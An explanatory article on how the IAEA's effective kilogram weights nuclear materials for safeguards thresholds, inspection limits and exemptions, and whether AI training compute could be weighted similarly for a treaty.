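# The IAEA Effective Kilogram and Whether Training Compute Could Be Weighted the Same Way

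## Why a treaty might need one unit for unlike things

The effective kilogram is a unit used in nuclear safeguards, the system through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. It measures plutonium, uranium of every grade and thorium on one scale, so that the same threshold can trigger a duty for any of them.

A weighted unit of this kind is an amount, measured on a scale or read from a logbook, multiplied by a hazard factor agreed in negotiation.

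People who draft rules for advanced AI can also count training compute, the amount of arithmetic a developer's computers perform while training a model. Several laws and proposals already impose duties based on it. As with the plain weight of nuclear material, equal amounts can carry very different hazards. The question is whether an AI treaty could count training compute roughly as safeguards count uranium, with a factor for how efficiently the developer used it, and whether states could agree on that factor and check it.

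### What the IAEA verifies

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). It covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory or under its control. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, an isotope that reactors make from thorium.

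The word "all" covers material that a state has failed to declare. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) lists three things the agency aims to detect under such an agreement: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the state. Safeguards do not apply to ore in a mine, and the full procedures begin only once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

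Most safeguards work is bookkeeping. A plant's operator measures the nuclear material that enters a defined area, leaves it and remains in it, and the state reports the figures. IAEA inspectors then take their own measurements and use seals and cameras to track the material between visits. In 2025, across all its types of agreement, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

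The IAEA has to rank nuclear materials. It could not watch every gram of every material with equal care, and the model agreement does not require this. The stated objective is the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities". To keep costs down, the IAEA is to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which someone could readily make a weapon, and to keep verification of other material to a minimum, provided this does not hamper safeguards.

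### Why plain kilograms mislead

Uranium comes in several isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that a neutron of any energy can split it, which makes it useful in a reactor or a bomb. Uranium-238, which makes up about 99.3% of natural uranium, is not fissile. Safeguards agreements define enrichment as the share by weight of uranium-235 and uranium-233 in the uranium. Written as a fraction, it is about 0.007 for natural uranium and 0.04 for uranium enriched to 4%. The word also means the industrial process that raises this share and leaves behind depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

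The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to less than 20 percent as low-enriched and uranium at or above that level as high-enriched. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors produce it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Natural thorium contains no fissile isotope, but in a reactor it turns into uranium-233, and a bomb requires about the same small amount of uranium-233 as of plutonium.

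The main division for safeguards is between direct-use and indirect-use material. Direct-use material can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. It includes high-enriched uranium, uranium-233, and plutonium containing less than 80% plutonium-238. All other nuclear material is indirect-use.

The agency also publishes a significant quantity for each material, which is the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass. The table lists it with the IAEA's estimate of the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal weapon components, assuming that the plants already exist and the other parts of the device are ready.

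| Material | Description | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Reactor-made element | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| High-enriched uranium | Enrichment of 0.20 or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium | Enrichment above natural, below 0.20 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
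| Natural uranium | Enrichment of about 0.007 | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Depleted uranium | Enrichment below natural | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | Becomes uranium-233 in a reactor | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

A kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, while a kilogram of natural uranium, which contains about seven grams of uranium-235, is only one ten-thousandth of one. On this measure, plutonium counts for 1,250 times as much as the same mass of natural uranium. It also needs less processing. Plutonium metal can be made into a weapon component in a matter of days, whereas natural uranium must first pass through an enrichment plant, or through a reactor and then a reprocessing plant that separates out the plutonium made in the reactor.

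A limit in plain kilograms therefore works badly wherever it is set. Suppose a treaty required notice of any shipment above 1,000 kg. A state could send 100 kg of plutonium abroad without notice, enough for twelve nuclear explosives by the agency's figures. It would have to report a shipment of two tonnes of natural uranium, a fifth of the amount needed for one explosive. Lowering the limit to one kilogram would cover the plutonium, but it would also require notice of nearly every trivial shipment of natural uranium in the world.

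Weight alone is a very poor measure of danger even within a single element. Before the American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, as AFP reported in Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. A bomb needs about 90%, and the 2015 agreement with Iran set a limit of 3.67%. At 60%, 440 kg of uranium contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. At 3.67%, the same weight would contain about 16 kg, roughly a fifth of the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. The same weight of natural uranium would be less than a twentieth of a significant quantity.

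States keep separate accounts for uranium, thorium and plutonium, but separate limits for each material would make an awkward trigger, meaning the value of a measured quantity at which a treaty duty, such as notification or licensing, begins. A state could stay just under every limit and have no duty, even if its combined holding justified inspection. Enrichment is also continuous, so any table of limits has abrupt jumps. In the table above, the figure for uranium at 0.199 is 75 kg of uranium-235, but at 0.20 it drops to 25 kg, though the two metals are practically the same. A weighted unit lets the agency add unlike materials together, and the weight can rise smoothly with enrichment. The effective kilogram does both, counting plutonium at its full weight and most enriched uranium by a rule that uses the square of its enrichment.

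### Training compute, a total and not a speed

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting these numbers as a computer works through a large amount of data, and a training run is the whole process from the starting values to a finished model. The adjustments are made through simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Because AI developers mainly use floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store values with a fractional part, the usual unit for counting these operations is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

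*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses "training compute" to mean the total number of operations in the training process. Without adjustment, that total is the run's raw compute.

This total is different from the speed of the hardware, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so a chip running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The total for a whole run is the FLOP per chip multiplied by the number of chips.

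A rule-maker would want the total because developers can train much the same model at very different speeds. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, a developer needs about 53,000 of these chips running for a week at full rated speed, or a thousand running for a little over a year. The larger cluster is 53 times as fast, but with the same method and data, both produce much the same model. A trigger based on speed would catch the developer with the larger cluster but could miss the other.

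Computing speed is useful in regulation because it describes the hardware someone owns. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required anyone with a computing cluster above a certain speed to report it, whether they meant to train models with it or only run them.

The case for using total compute as a trigger rests partly on scaling laws, the measured patterns in how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities also improve, but less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that during the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests score answers. Whether or not they are right, compute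 is a fair guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to any particular skill.

The other reasons for using compute are practical, and they may matter more for a treaty. Developers have to plan their chips and time in advance, so they can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Very large training runs are also so expensive that rules limited to them would exempt most universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be an initial filter that determines which developers must report and test their models, and that the test results should then determine which precautions those developers have to take.

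Even the raw total needs a convention about what to include. After pre-training, the main run on a broad mass of data, developers usually refine a model with further training. The EU's law includes the compute used for this further training and for generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now, because leading developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training than they did then.

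### Equal totals, unequal models

Two developers could each use exactly 10^25 FLOP for training and, for several reasons, end up with models of different ability.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in ability for several reasons. Scaling laws describe a best ratio of parameters to data for a given amount of compute, so a developer who trains too large a model on too little data gets a less capable model for the same compute. A better architecture or training algorithm also gets more out of each operation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A developer could therefore refine only one of two copies of a pre-trained model and have two models with nearly the same total compute but a wide gap in ability.

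Methods also improve with time, so developers can match the same models with less compute and stay below a fixed trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports estimates from the early 2020s that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. That rate is dated, but it shows the size of the effect. Over three years it gives four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. If a treaty fixed its trigger at 10^25 FLOP, a developer starting three years later could match the models the trigger was meant to catch with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and would not have to notify anyone.

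Heim and Koessler describe this as a gradual advance in technique across the field, distinct from active evasion, and note that regulators can move a threshold as the field advances. Moving the threshold accounts for change over time, but it helps less when two laboratories train models in the same month and only one has the best methods, because a single threshold in raw FLOP applies equally to both runs.

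Training methods pose the same problem for compute that enrichment poses for uranium. A treaty could similarly multiply raw compute by an efficiency weight, which would give what AI researchers call effective compute. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Weighting uranium is far easier, because enrichment is a property of the metal that a laboratory can measure in a small sample. A training method's efficiency can be defined only relative to another method, which the parties to a treaty would have to choose.

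## How the effective kilogram is calculated and what it decides

An inspector needs only the material's weight and, for uranium, its enrichment to calculate a quantity in effective kilograms. Paragraph 104 of the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, gives the factor by which to multiply the weight.

| Material | Multiply the weight in kilograms by | Weight that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
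| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium, enrichment of 0.01 (1%) or more | The square of the enrichment | 25 kg at 20%, 625 kg at 4% |
| Uranium, enrichment between 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium, enrichment of 0.005 or less | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

The weight of natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235, is multiplied by 0.0001, so ten tonnes make one effective kilogram. Twenty tonnes of thorium also make one. A hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% make 100 × 0.2², or 4. A tonne at 4%, a typical grade for reactor fuel, makes 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6. The 440 kg of 60% uranium that Iran held in 2025 makes about 158 effective kilograms, while the same weight at 3.67% makes about 0.6.

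Multiplying the weight of uranium by its enrichment gives the weight of the fissile isotopes in it. Multiplying by the enrichment again reduces that figure, and the reduction is larger when the uranium contains a higher proportion of uranium-238. A kilogram of uranium-235 therefore counts as 0.93 effective kilograms in uranium enriched to 93%, but only 0.04 in uranium enriched to 4%. Pure uranium-233 has an enrichment of 1 under the agreement's definition, so each kilogram counts as one effective kilogram, as it does for plutonium.

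The factor is the square of the enrichment for uranium enriched to 1% or more. At 1% the square is 0.0001, the same as the flat factor for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, so the factor does not jump there. At 0.5% the factor drops by half.

The calculation requires no new measurements. For enriched uranium, states already report both the total grams and the grams of uranium-235 and uranium-233. For mixed material, the agency converts each element separately and adds the results. A load of reactor fuel that contains 50 kg of plutonium and 950 kg of depleted uranium comes to 50.0475 effective kilograms, of which the uranium contributes only 0.0475.

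Some official glossaries misstate the definition. The US Department of Energy's *Effective Kilogram* puts depleted uranium and thorium on separate lines and gives no factor for depleted uranium. A reader could conclude that depleted uranium counts at full weight, so that 20 tonnes of it would be 20,000 effective kilograms. The IAEA's own text puts both materials on one line, which ends "and for thorium, its weight in kilograms multiplied by 0.00005", and the factor applies to both.

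The definition is older than the model agreement. *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), the IAEA's earlier rulebook, known as INFCIRC/66, has the same factors. States then copied the wording into their own agreements. East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), printed the definition word for word in April 1972.

### Facilities and shipments

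Under paragraph 106, reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and separate stores are "facilities" however little nuclear material they hold. Any other place is a facility if people customarily use more than one effective kilogram there. If they use one or less, the IAEA calls it a "location outside facilities".

A university laboratory might work with 500 g of plutonium, 3 kg of uranium enriched to 20% and two tonnes of natural uranium. Its total would be 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.2, or 0.82 effective kilograms, so it would be a location outside facilities. Another 200 g of plutonium would bring the total to 1.02 and make the laboratory a facility, even though it would still hold less than a kilogram of plutonium.

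Safeguards apply to both facilities and locations outside facilities, but the state must do far more paperwork for a facility. Under the IAEA's model agreement, it must describe the facility's purpose, capacity and layout, the form and flow of the material inside, the features that contain the material and the procedures for measuring it. For a new facility, the state must provide this description as early as possible before any nuclear material arrives. The agency may send inspectors to check the description against the building. The state must also keep operating records. For a location outside facilities, it only has to give the user's name and address and a general description of the material's use and the accounting procedures.

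The same quantity determines when a state must notify the agency of international shipments. Paragraph 92 requires advance notice of any export above one effective kilogram, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The notice identifies the material, its destination, the expected dates and, if possible, the quantity and composition. It lets inspectors measure the material and seal the containers before the shipment leaves, although the agency may not delay it. Paragraph 95 requires notice of imports above one effective kilogram as far ahead as possible, and no later than the day the receiving state takes responsibility for the material. Inspectors can then attend the unpacking but may not delay it.

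Counting in effective kilograms avoids the problem with a limit of 1,000 plain kilograms, which would require notice for an export of two tonnes of natural uranium but not for one of 100 kg of plutonium. The plutonium counts as 100 effective kilograms and needs notice, while the uranium counts as 0.2 and does not.

An exporter could try to avoid the duty by splitting a consignment, so paragraph 92 applies to the combined total of successive shipments to the same state within three months. Four shipments of 300 g of plutonium each to one country in that time total 1.2 effective kilograms and require notice, though each alone is below the limit. Paragraph 95 has a matching rule for imports from the same state.

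The rule adds shipments together only if they go to the same country within three months, so a state could send 900 g of plutonium to each of three countries in a month without advance notice. The agency would still find out, because the state must report every export as an inventory change within 30 days of the end of the month. But the agency would lose the opportunity to measure and seal the material before it left.

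### Ceilings on inspection

Paragraph 79 allows at most one routine inspection a year at a site with five effective kilograms or less, which corresponds to 5 kg of plutonium, 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, about 3.1 tonnes enriched to 4%, or 50 tonnes of natural uranium. The limit applies to the site's contents or its annual throughput, whichever is larger. Throughput is the amount a plant would send out in a year at nominal capacity, so running a plant at half speed for a year does not reduce the inspections it is subject to.

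Paragraph 80 limits how much time inspectors may spend on routine inspections of facilities above five effective kilograms. A man-day, which the IAEA's glossary now calls a person-day, is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. The agreement counts 300 man-days as a man-year. In the table, E is the facility's contents or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater.

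| Type of facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Reactors and sealed stores | 50 man-days |
| Other facilities with plutonium or uranium above 5% | 30 × √E man-days, with a minimum ceiling of 450 |
| All other facilities | 100 + 0.4 × E man-days |

A plant that makes 500 tonnes of reactor fuel a year from uranium enriched to 4% has a throughput of 500,000 × 0.04², or 800 effective kilograms, so E is 800. Its inspection ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 800, or 420 man-days. Doubling the plant's output would raise E to 1,600 and the ceiling to 740 man-days.

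For a plutonium plant, the minimum of 450 man-days often sets the ceiling. With 100 kg of plutonium, the formula gives 30 × √100 = 300 man-days, so the ceiling is 450. The formula exceeds the minimum only when E passes 225, and above that point four times as much plutonium only doubles the ceiling. A plant handling 900 kg a year would have a ceiling of 900 man-days, and one handling eight tonnes would have a ceiling of about 2,680, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year. The IAEA notes that at plants with large amounts of plutonium or high-enriched uranium, the allowance can in practice permit continuous inspection.

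These ceilings depend on the type of material as well as on the effective kilogram, because the type decides which formula applies. A plant with 6 kg of plutonium has a ceiling of 450 man-days, higher than the 500-tonne fuel plant's 420, although its E is only 6 and the fuel plant's is 800. Switching between formulas also brings back the kind of jump that a smooth weight is supposed to avoid. If the fuel plant used uranium enriched to exactly 5%, E would be 1,250 and the ceiling 600 man-days. With uranium very slightly above 5%, E would hardly change, but the square-root formula would apply and the ceiling would rise to about 1,060.

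All of these are upper limits, and they protect the state from excessive inspection. The model agreement requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. When the agency sets the actual effort, it must consider factors that include how accessible the material is, how well the state's own accounting works and how much the state depends on other countries for fuel or processing. The state and the agency then put an estimate of the inspection effort for each facility into the detailed arrangements attached to the agreement. They can also change the limits if the agency's governing board finds the change reasonable. Special inspections can exceed the routine limits when the state's information is inadequate or it reports an unusual loss.

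The 1968 rulebook used effective kilograms to set how often inspectors could visit. A reactor holding up to one effective kilogram had no routine inspections, and a reactor holding between one and five had at most one a year. Each further five effective kilograms allowed another annual inspection, up to twelve, and above 60 the IAEA had a right of access at all times. It had the same right at a fuel fabrication plant under safeguards once the inventory or annual input passed five effective kilograms. A plant with E = 800 would therefore have been open to inspectors at any time under the 1968 rules, whereas the 1972 agreement, which uses the same unit, limits routine inspection there to 420 man-days.

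### What happens when an operator dilutes uranium

Because the formula squares the enrichment, an operator who mixes enriched uranium with less enriched uranium lowers the total number of effective kilograms, even though the total weight of uranium stays the same.

A kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% counts as 0.865 effective kilograms. Diluting it to 4% takes about 27 kg of natural uranium and produces about 28 kg of fuel-grade material, which counts as 28 × 0.0016, or about 0.045 effective kilograms. The effective kilogram count falls by about 95%, even though the blend contains more uranium-235 than the original kilogram because the natural uranium adds some.

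The general rule is simple enough to write down. If an operator blends weights M1 and M2 of uranium with enrichments e1 and e2, both at least 1%, the total falls by

M1 × M2 / (M1 + M2) × (e1 − e2)^2

effective kilograms. Blending lots of equal enrichment changes nothing, and the loss grows with the square of the difference between them.

The drop is justified because dilution to 4% turns direct-use material into indirect-use material. Enrichment raises the figure. A plant that starts with ten tonnes of natural uranium, or one effective kilogram, could make about 50 kg at 93%, leaving depleted uranium at 0.25%. That product counts as 43 effective kilograms, though the plant has received no more uranium. A plant's books would never balance in effective kilograms, because the total changes with enrichment and dilution. The agency therefore keeps its accounts in grams and kilograms, and converts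 to effective kilograms when it has to compare a quantity with a limit.

Under a comprehensive agreement, diluting uranium does not remove it from safeguards, but it can bring a quantity below a limit. (Exemption and termination have separate rules, which do not use the effective kilogram.) Twenty kilograms at 93% count as 17.3 effective kilograms. Diluted to 4%, they become about 561 kg but count as only 0.9 effective kilograms, so the state can export them without advance notice. That seems tolerable, because the recipient would need an enrichment plant to get weapons material back.

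Older agreements under INFCIRC/66, which still apply in a few states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cover particular supplies and plants instead of everything in the country, so one plant may hold both safeguarded and unsafeguarded uranium. If the operator mixes them, the agency has to decide how much of the mixture to safeguard. A rule based on plain weight would be easy to exploit. The operator could blend a safeguarded kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% down to 4%, leave one kilogram of the result under safeguards and keep the other 27 free of inspection.

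Annex II, paragraph 11 of the IAEA's 1968 rules prevents this. The whole blend stays under safeguards if the safeguarded material supplied at least 30% of the blend's fissionable isotopes and the blending raised the concentration of those isotopes in the unsafeguarded material. In the example, the safeguarded kilogram supplied about 83% of the uranium-235, and blending raised the uranium-235 concentration in the natural uranium from 0.7% to 4%, so all 28 kg would stay under safeguards.

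In other cases the agency has to safeguard only part of a uranium blend, but that part must contain at least as many effective kilograms as the original safeguarded uranium. Suppose an operator mixes 100 kg of safeguarded uranium enriched to 5% with a tonne of unsafeguarded uranium enriched to 4%. The safeguarded lot supplied only 11% of the blend's uranium-235, so the agency can leave most of the blend unsafeguarded. The original 100 kg counted as 0.25 effective kilograms. The blend is enriched to about 4.09%, so it takes roughly 149 kg of it to reach 0.25, and the safeguarded weight rises by about half to make up for the dilution. If the whole blend contains fewer effective kilograms than the original, all of it stays under safeguards.

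A second minimum covers blending with more highly enriched uranium. If the 100 kg had been enriched to 4% and the unsafeguarded tonne to 5%, about 66 kg of the blend would have matched the original lot in effective kilograms. But those 66 kg would contain only about 3.3 kg of uranium-235, and the original lot contained 4 kg. The rules require the safeguarded part to contain at least as many fissionable atoms as before, so about 81.5 kg of the blend would have to be safeguarded.

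Plutonium mixed with other plutonium follows a similar rule, based on the square of the share of fissionable isotopes, even though the effective kilogram counts plutonium by weight alone. If an operator mixes uranium with plutonium, the agency safeguards the entire mixture until someone separates them. For both uranium and plutonium, then, the drafters saw that a measure that falls when material is diluted needs a second rule to determine which safeguards still apply to the diluted material.

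### How the agency plans inspections now

These limits remain part of the agreements, but they are a poor guide to how the agency chooses where to send inspectors. From 1988 to 1995 it developed the Safeguards Criteria, which set out standard inspection activities for each type of facility, with their frequency and intensity. The criteria use the significant quantity. At each facility, inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over the whole accounting period. They also check at intervals during the year for a sudden large removal.

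The fuel plant with an annual throughput of 800 effective kilograms handles 20 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, or about 267 significant quantities. The effective kilogram figure determines the maximum time that inspectors may spend there, while the significant quantity sets how small a loss they need to be able to detect.

Under the Safeguards Criteria, the agency assumed that any state might have the plants needed to turn diverted material into a weapon. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states, it began to look at each country's nuclear programme as a whole. It now writes state-level safeguards approaches, internal plans that each take account of one country's nuclear industry, accounting system, cooperation with inspectors and several other factors. The IAEA (2014) explained that checking the nuclear accounts in the field remains central,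 but that safeguards activities should serve defined technical objectives instead of following a mechanical routine.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method for planning this work. Analysts first list the plausible routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. For example, the state might divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly, and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. Analysts then estimate how long each route would take, using standard processing times that national experts helped set for a model secret plant. They class routes of two years or less as "near term", those between two and five years as "medium term", and anything longer as "long term".

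The analysts set a target for detecting each step on a route, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Short routes and those involving sensitive material get higher targets, and so more frequent and intensive checks. A team then chooses inspections and other checks that should meet the targets, and looks for ways to meet several targets with one visit. To detect steps that a state might take in secret, the team also relies on analysis at headquarters and on access to places beyond the declared plants.

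By June 2025, the IAEA had used this refined method for 45 states. All of them had a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access, and the agency had already concluded that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. The agency was still adapting the method for states about which it had not reached this conclusion and for those with no additional protocol.

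The IAEA does not use the effective kilogram in this analysis of routes. It would be a poor substitute for the analysis because it does not reflect whether a country has a reprocessing plant or how quickly it could build one. But the IAEA says explicitly that the new method leaves states' rights and obligations unchanged, and its planners must still follow the old limits. At the 500-tonne fuel plant, they can schedule up to 420 man-days of routine inspection a year. To exceed that, they would need grounds for a special inspection or the state's agreement to a higher limit.

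## Exemption and termination use different rules

Nuclear material can leave safeguards in two ways without leaving the country. The state can ask the IAEA to exempt it, usually because the amount is small or its use is unrelated to nuclear energy. Or the agency can terminate safeguards because the material is gone or nobody could practically recover it. Neither rule uses the effective kilogram to set its limits, though people often assume that both do.

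Even the IAEA's own *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013), written for countries with hardly any nuclear material, contains this mistake. Its section on exemption describes a small quantity as "less than one effective kilogram". Fourteen pages earlier, the guide lists the real limits, which come from paragraph 37 of the model agreement and follow a different formula.

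### How much a state can have exempted

Paragraph 37 gives each state four allowances, which it can use at the same time. Three are in plain tonnes: ten of natural uranium (including depleted uranium above 0.5%), twenty of uranium depleted to 0.5% or less, and twenty of thorium. The other is one kilogram of special fissionable material, and this kilogram is a weighted one:

- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
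- Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight times its enrichment.
- Uranium above natural enrichment but below 20% counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment.

The factor of five, which goes back to limits from 1961, makes the two uranium rules give the same result at 20% enrichment. Each kilogram counts as 0.2 whether its weight is multiplied by the enrichment (0.2) or by five times the enrichment squared (5 × 0.2²).

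| Material | Largest exempt amount | Value in effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 4% | 125 kg | 0.2 |
| Uranium at 20% | 5 kg | 0.2 |
| Uranium at 93% | about 1.08 kg | 0.93 |
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Depleted uranium, 0.5% or less | 20 tonnes | 1 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 |

If the exemption limit were one effective kilogram, a state could have 25 kg of uranium exempted at 20% enrichment, or 625 kg at 4%, five times what the actual rule allows. But for a state with material in all four categories, that limit would be stricter than the actual rule, because the four allowances together can total four effective kilograms.

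The two formulas also treat dilution differently. At 20% enrichment and above, the exemption rule counts the fissile uranium, so an operator gains nothing under that rule by diluting from 93% to 20%. Diluting with natural uranium slightly raises the exemption count, from 0.93 to about 0.96 for each original kilogram, because the natural uranium adds some uranium-235. The same dilution cuts the effective kilograms by almost four fifths. Dilution uses up less of the exemption allowance only when it takes the enrichment below 20%.

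The limits apply to everything exempt in the country at any one time, so a state cannot have another kilogram exempted each year or at each site. A state with 300 g of exempt plutonium and 50 kg of exempt uranium at 4% has used 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 kg of its allowance. Adding 1.5 kg of uranium at 20% would use up the rest. The IAEA's board can raise the limits, but only for all states alike.

The limit for natural uranium is ten tonnes, but uranium enriched very slightly above the natural level falls under the squared formula, which oddly allows only about four.

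The confusion with the effective kilogram may come from the 1968 rulebook, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Paragraph 21 of the rulebook has the same exemption formula. But paragraph 24, which covers suspending safeguards while material is away for processing or research, allows one effective kilogram of special fissionable material and the same tonnages of natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Under those rules, a state could have safeguards suspended on 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20% but could have only 5 kg exempted.

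### Exemption by use

Paragraph 36 covers material that matters little because of what it is or what people do with it. The agency must exempt three kinds on request:

- special fissionable material in gram quantities or less, used as a sensing component in an instrument;
- nuclear material in non-nuclear use, if someone could still recover it;
- plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238, which the agency does not class as direct-use material.

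Non-nuclear use means using material for properties such as density or chemical behaviour. Depleted uranium is very dense, so manufacturers put it in crane counterweights and in the shielding around the radioactive source in cancer-treatment machines. Paragraph 36 sets no limit on the total amount for such uses. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a stricter rule for US requests. Its regulation *Exemption from IAEA safeguards* also requires material in these categories to stay within the quantity limits in the country's safeguards agreements.

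Exemption takes the material off the safeguards inventory. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, the fill-in-the-blanks version of the model agreement, classes exemption as a decrease in inventory, as it does export. The state no longer has to include the material in its regular accounts, and inspectors no longer check it.

The IAEA still tells states to keep controlling exempt material and monitoring its use and location. The state must arrange for safeguards to apply again, which the agency calls de-exemption, before anyone exports the material or processes or stores it together with safeguarded material. A shielded container that only passes through another country without changing owner does not normally need a report.

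A state with an additional protocol must also declare the quantities, uses and locations of material exempted under paragraph 37. It does not have to describe a site if everything there is exempt. These declarations are useful because the allowance for natural uranium is ten tonnes, which is one significant quantity.

### Small quantities protocols

The limits in paragraph 37 also help determine which states can have a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of its detailed procedures. This use of the limits probably affects more countries than exemption does. More than 100 states had concluded a protocol by 2013.

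Under the original text of 1974, a state qualified if its nuclear material stayed within the paragraph 37 limits for each type and none of it was in a facility. The effective kilogram matters here only because the definition of a facility includes a limit of one effective kilogram.

The two tests can give different results. The university laboratory with 0.82 effective kilograms is not a facility, but its 500 g of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium at 20% count as 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1 kg, under paragraph 37, so its country could not have a protocol. A laboratory with 900 g of plutonium and two tonnes of natural uranium would be within both of the relevant paragraph 37 limits, but at 1.1 effective kilograms it would be a facility, and its country could not have a protocol for that reason.

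The original protocol's basic flaw was that the agency could not check whether a state qualified. The state did not have to provide an initial report of its nuclear material, and the protocol suspended the agency's right to inspect. A state could also build a reactor and keep the protocol until it brought in nuclear material, if it gave six months' notice.

In September 2005, when 76 states had protocols in force according to the IAEA, the agency's board decided that the protocol's text was a weakness in the safeguards system. The revised version, in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), kept the quantity limits but made three other changes. A state with an existing or planned facility can no longer have a protocol, even if the building is empty. States must send the agency an initial report of all their nuclear material and tell it as soon as they decide to build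 a facility. Inspectors can visit to check the report.

The board could not impose the new text on states that already had a protocol. Each had to accept it in an exchange of letters, and in 2013 the IAEA was still urging the remaining states to do so. The episode shows that exempting small users from a treaty is risky, because even with a good formula, a limit on quantity does little if nobody can check the quantity.

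### When safeguards end

The agreement has no formula for termination. Under paragraph 11, safeguards end when the agency determines that material has been consumed, that it is too dilute for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or that it "has become practicably irrecoverable". Uranium that has fissioned in a reactor is an easy case, but waste is harder to judge because a chemist can recover almost any material from it at some cost.

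Under paragraph 13, a state that wants to use material in products such as alloys or ceramics must first agree with the agency on when safeguards may end. Paragraph 35 allows them to end only if both consider the material practicably irrecoverable. If it is recoverable, the state can ask for an exemption instead. If a state does not want to process residues for now but they fail the test in paragraph 11, paragraph 35 requires the state and the agency to consult on suitable safeguards measures.

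The agency has filled the gap with internal policy. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) defines "practicably irrecoverable" to mean that making similar material from scratch would be more economical than extracting it from the waste. The agency usually negotiates the limits case by case. It allows higher concentrations in waste that is harder to take apart, such as glass or ceramic, or so radioactive that workers would need a hot cell, a heavily shielded room with remote handling. For loose waste, it also limits the total to a percentage of the plant's inventory or throughput, a percentage of a significant quantity across the whole state, or both.

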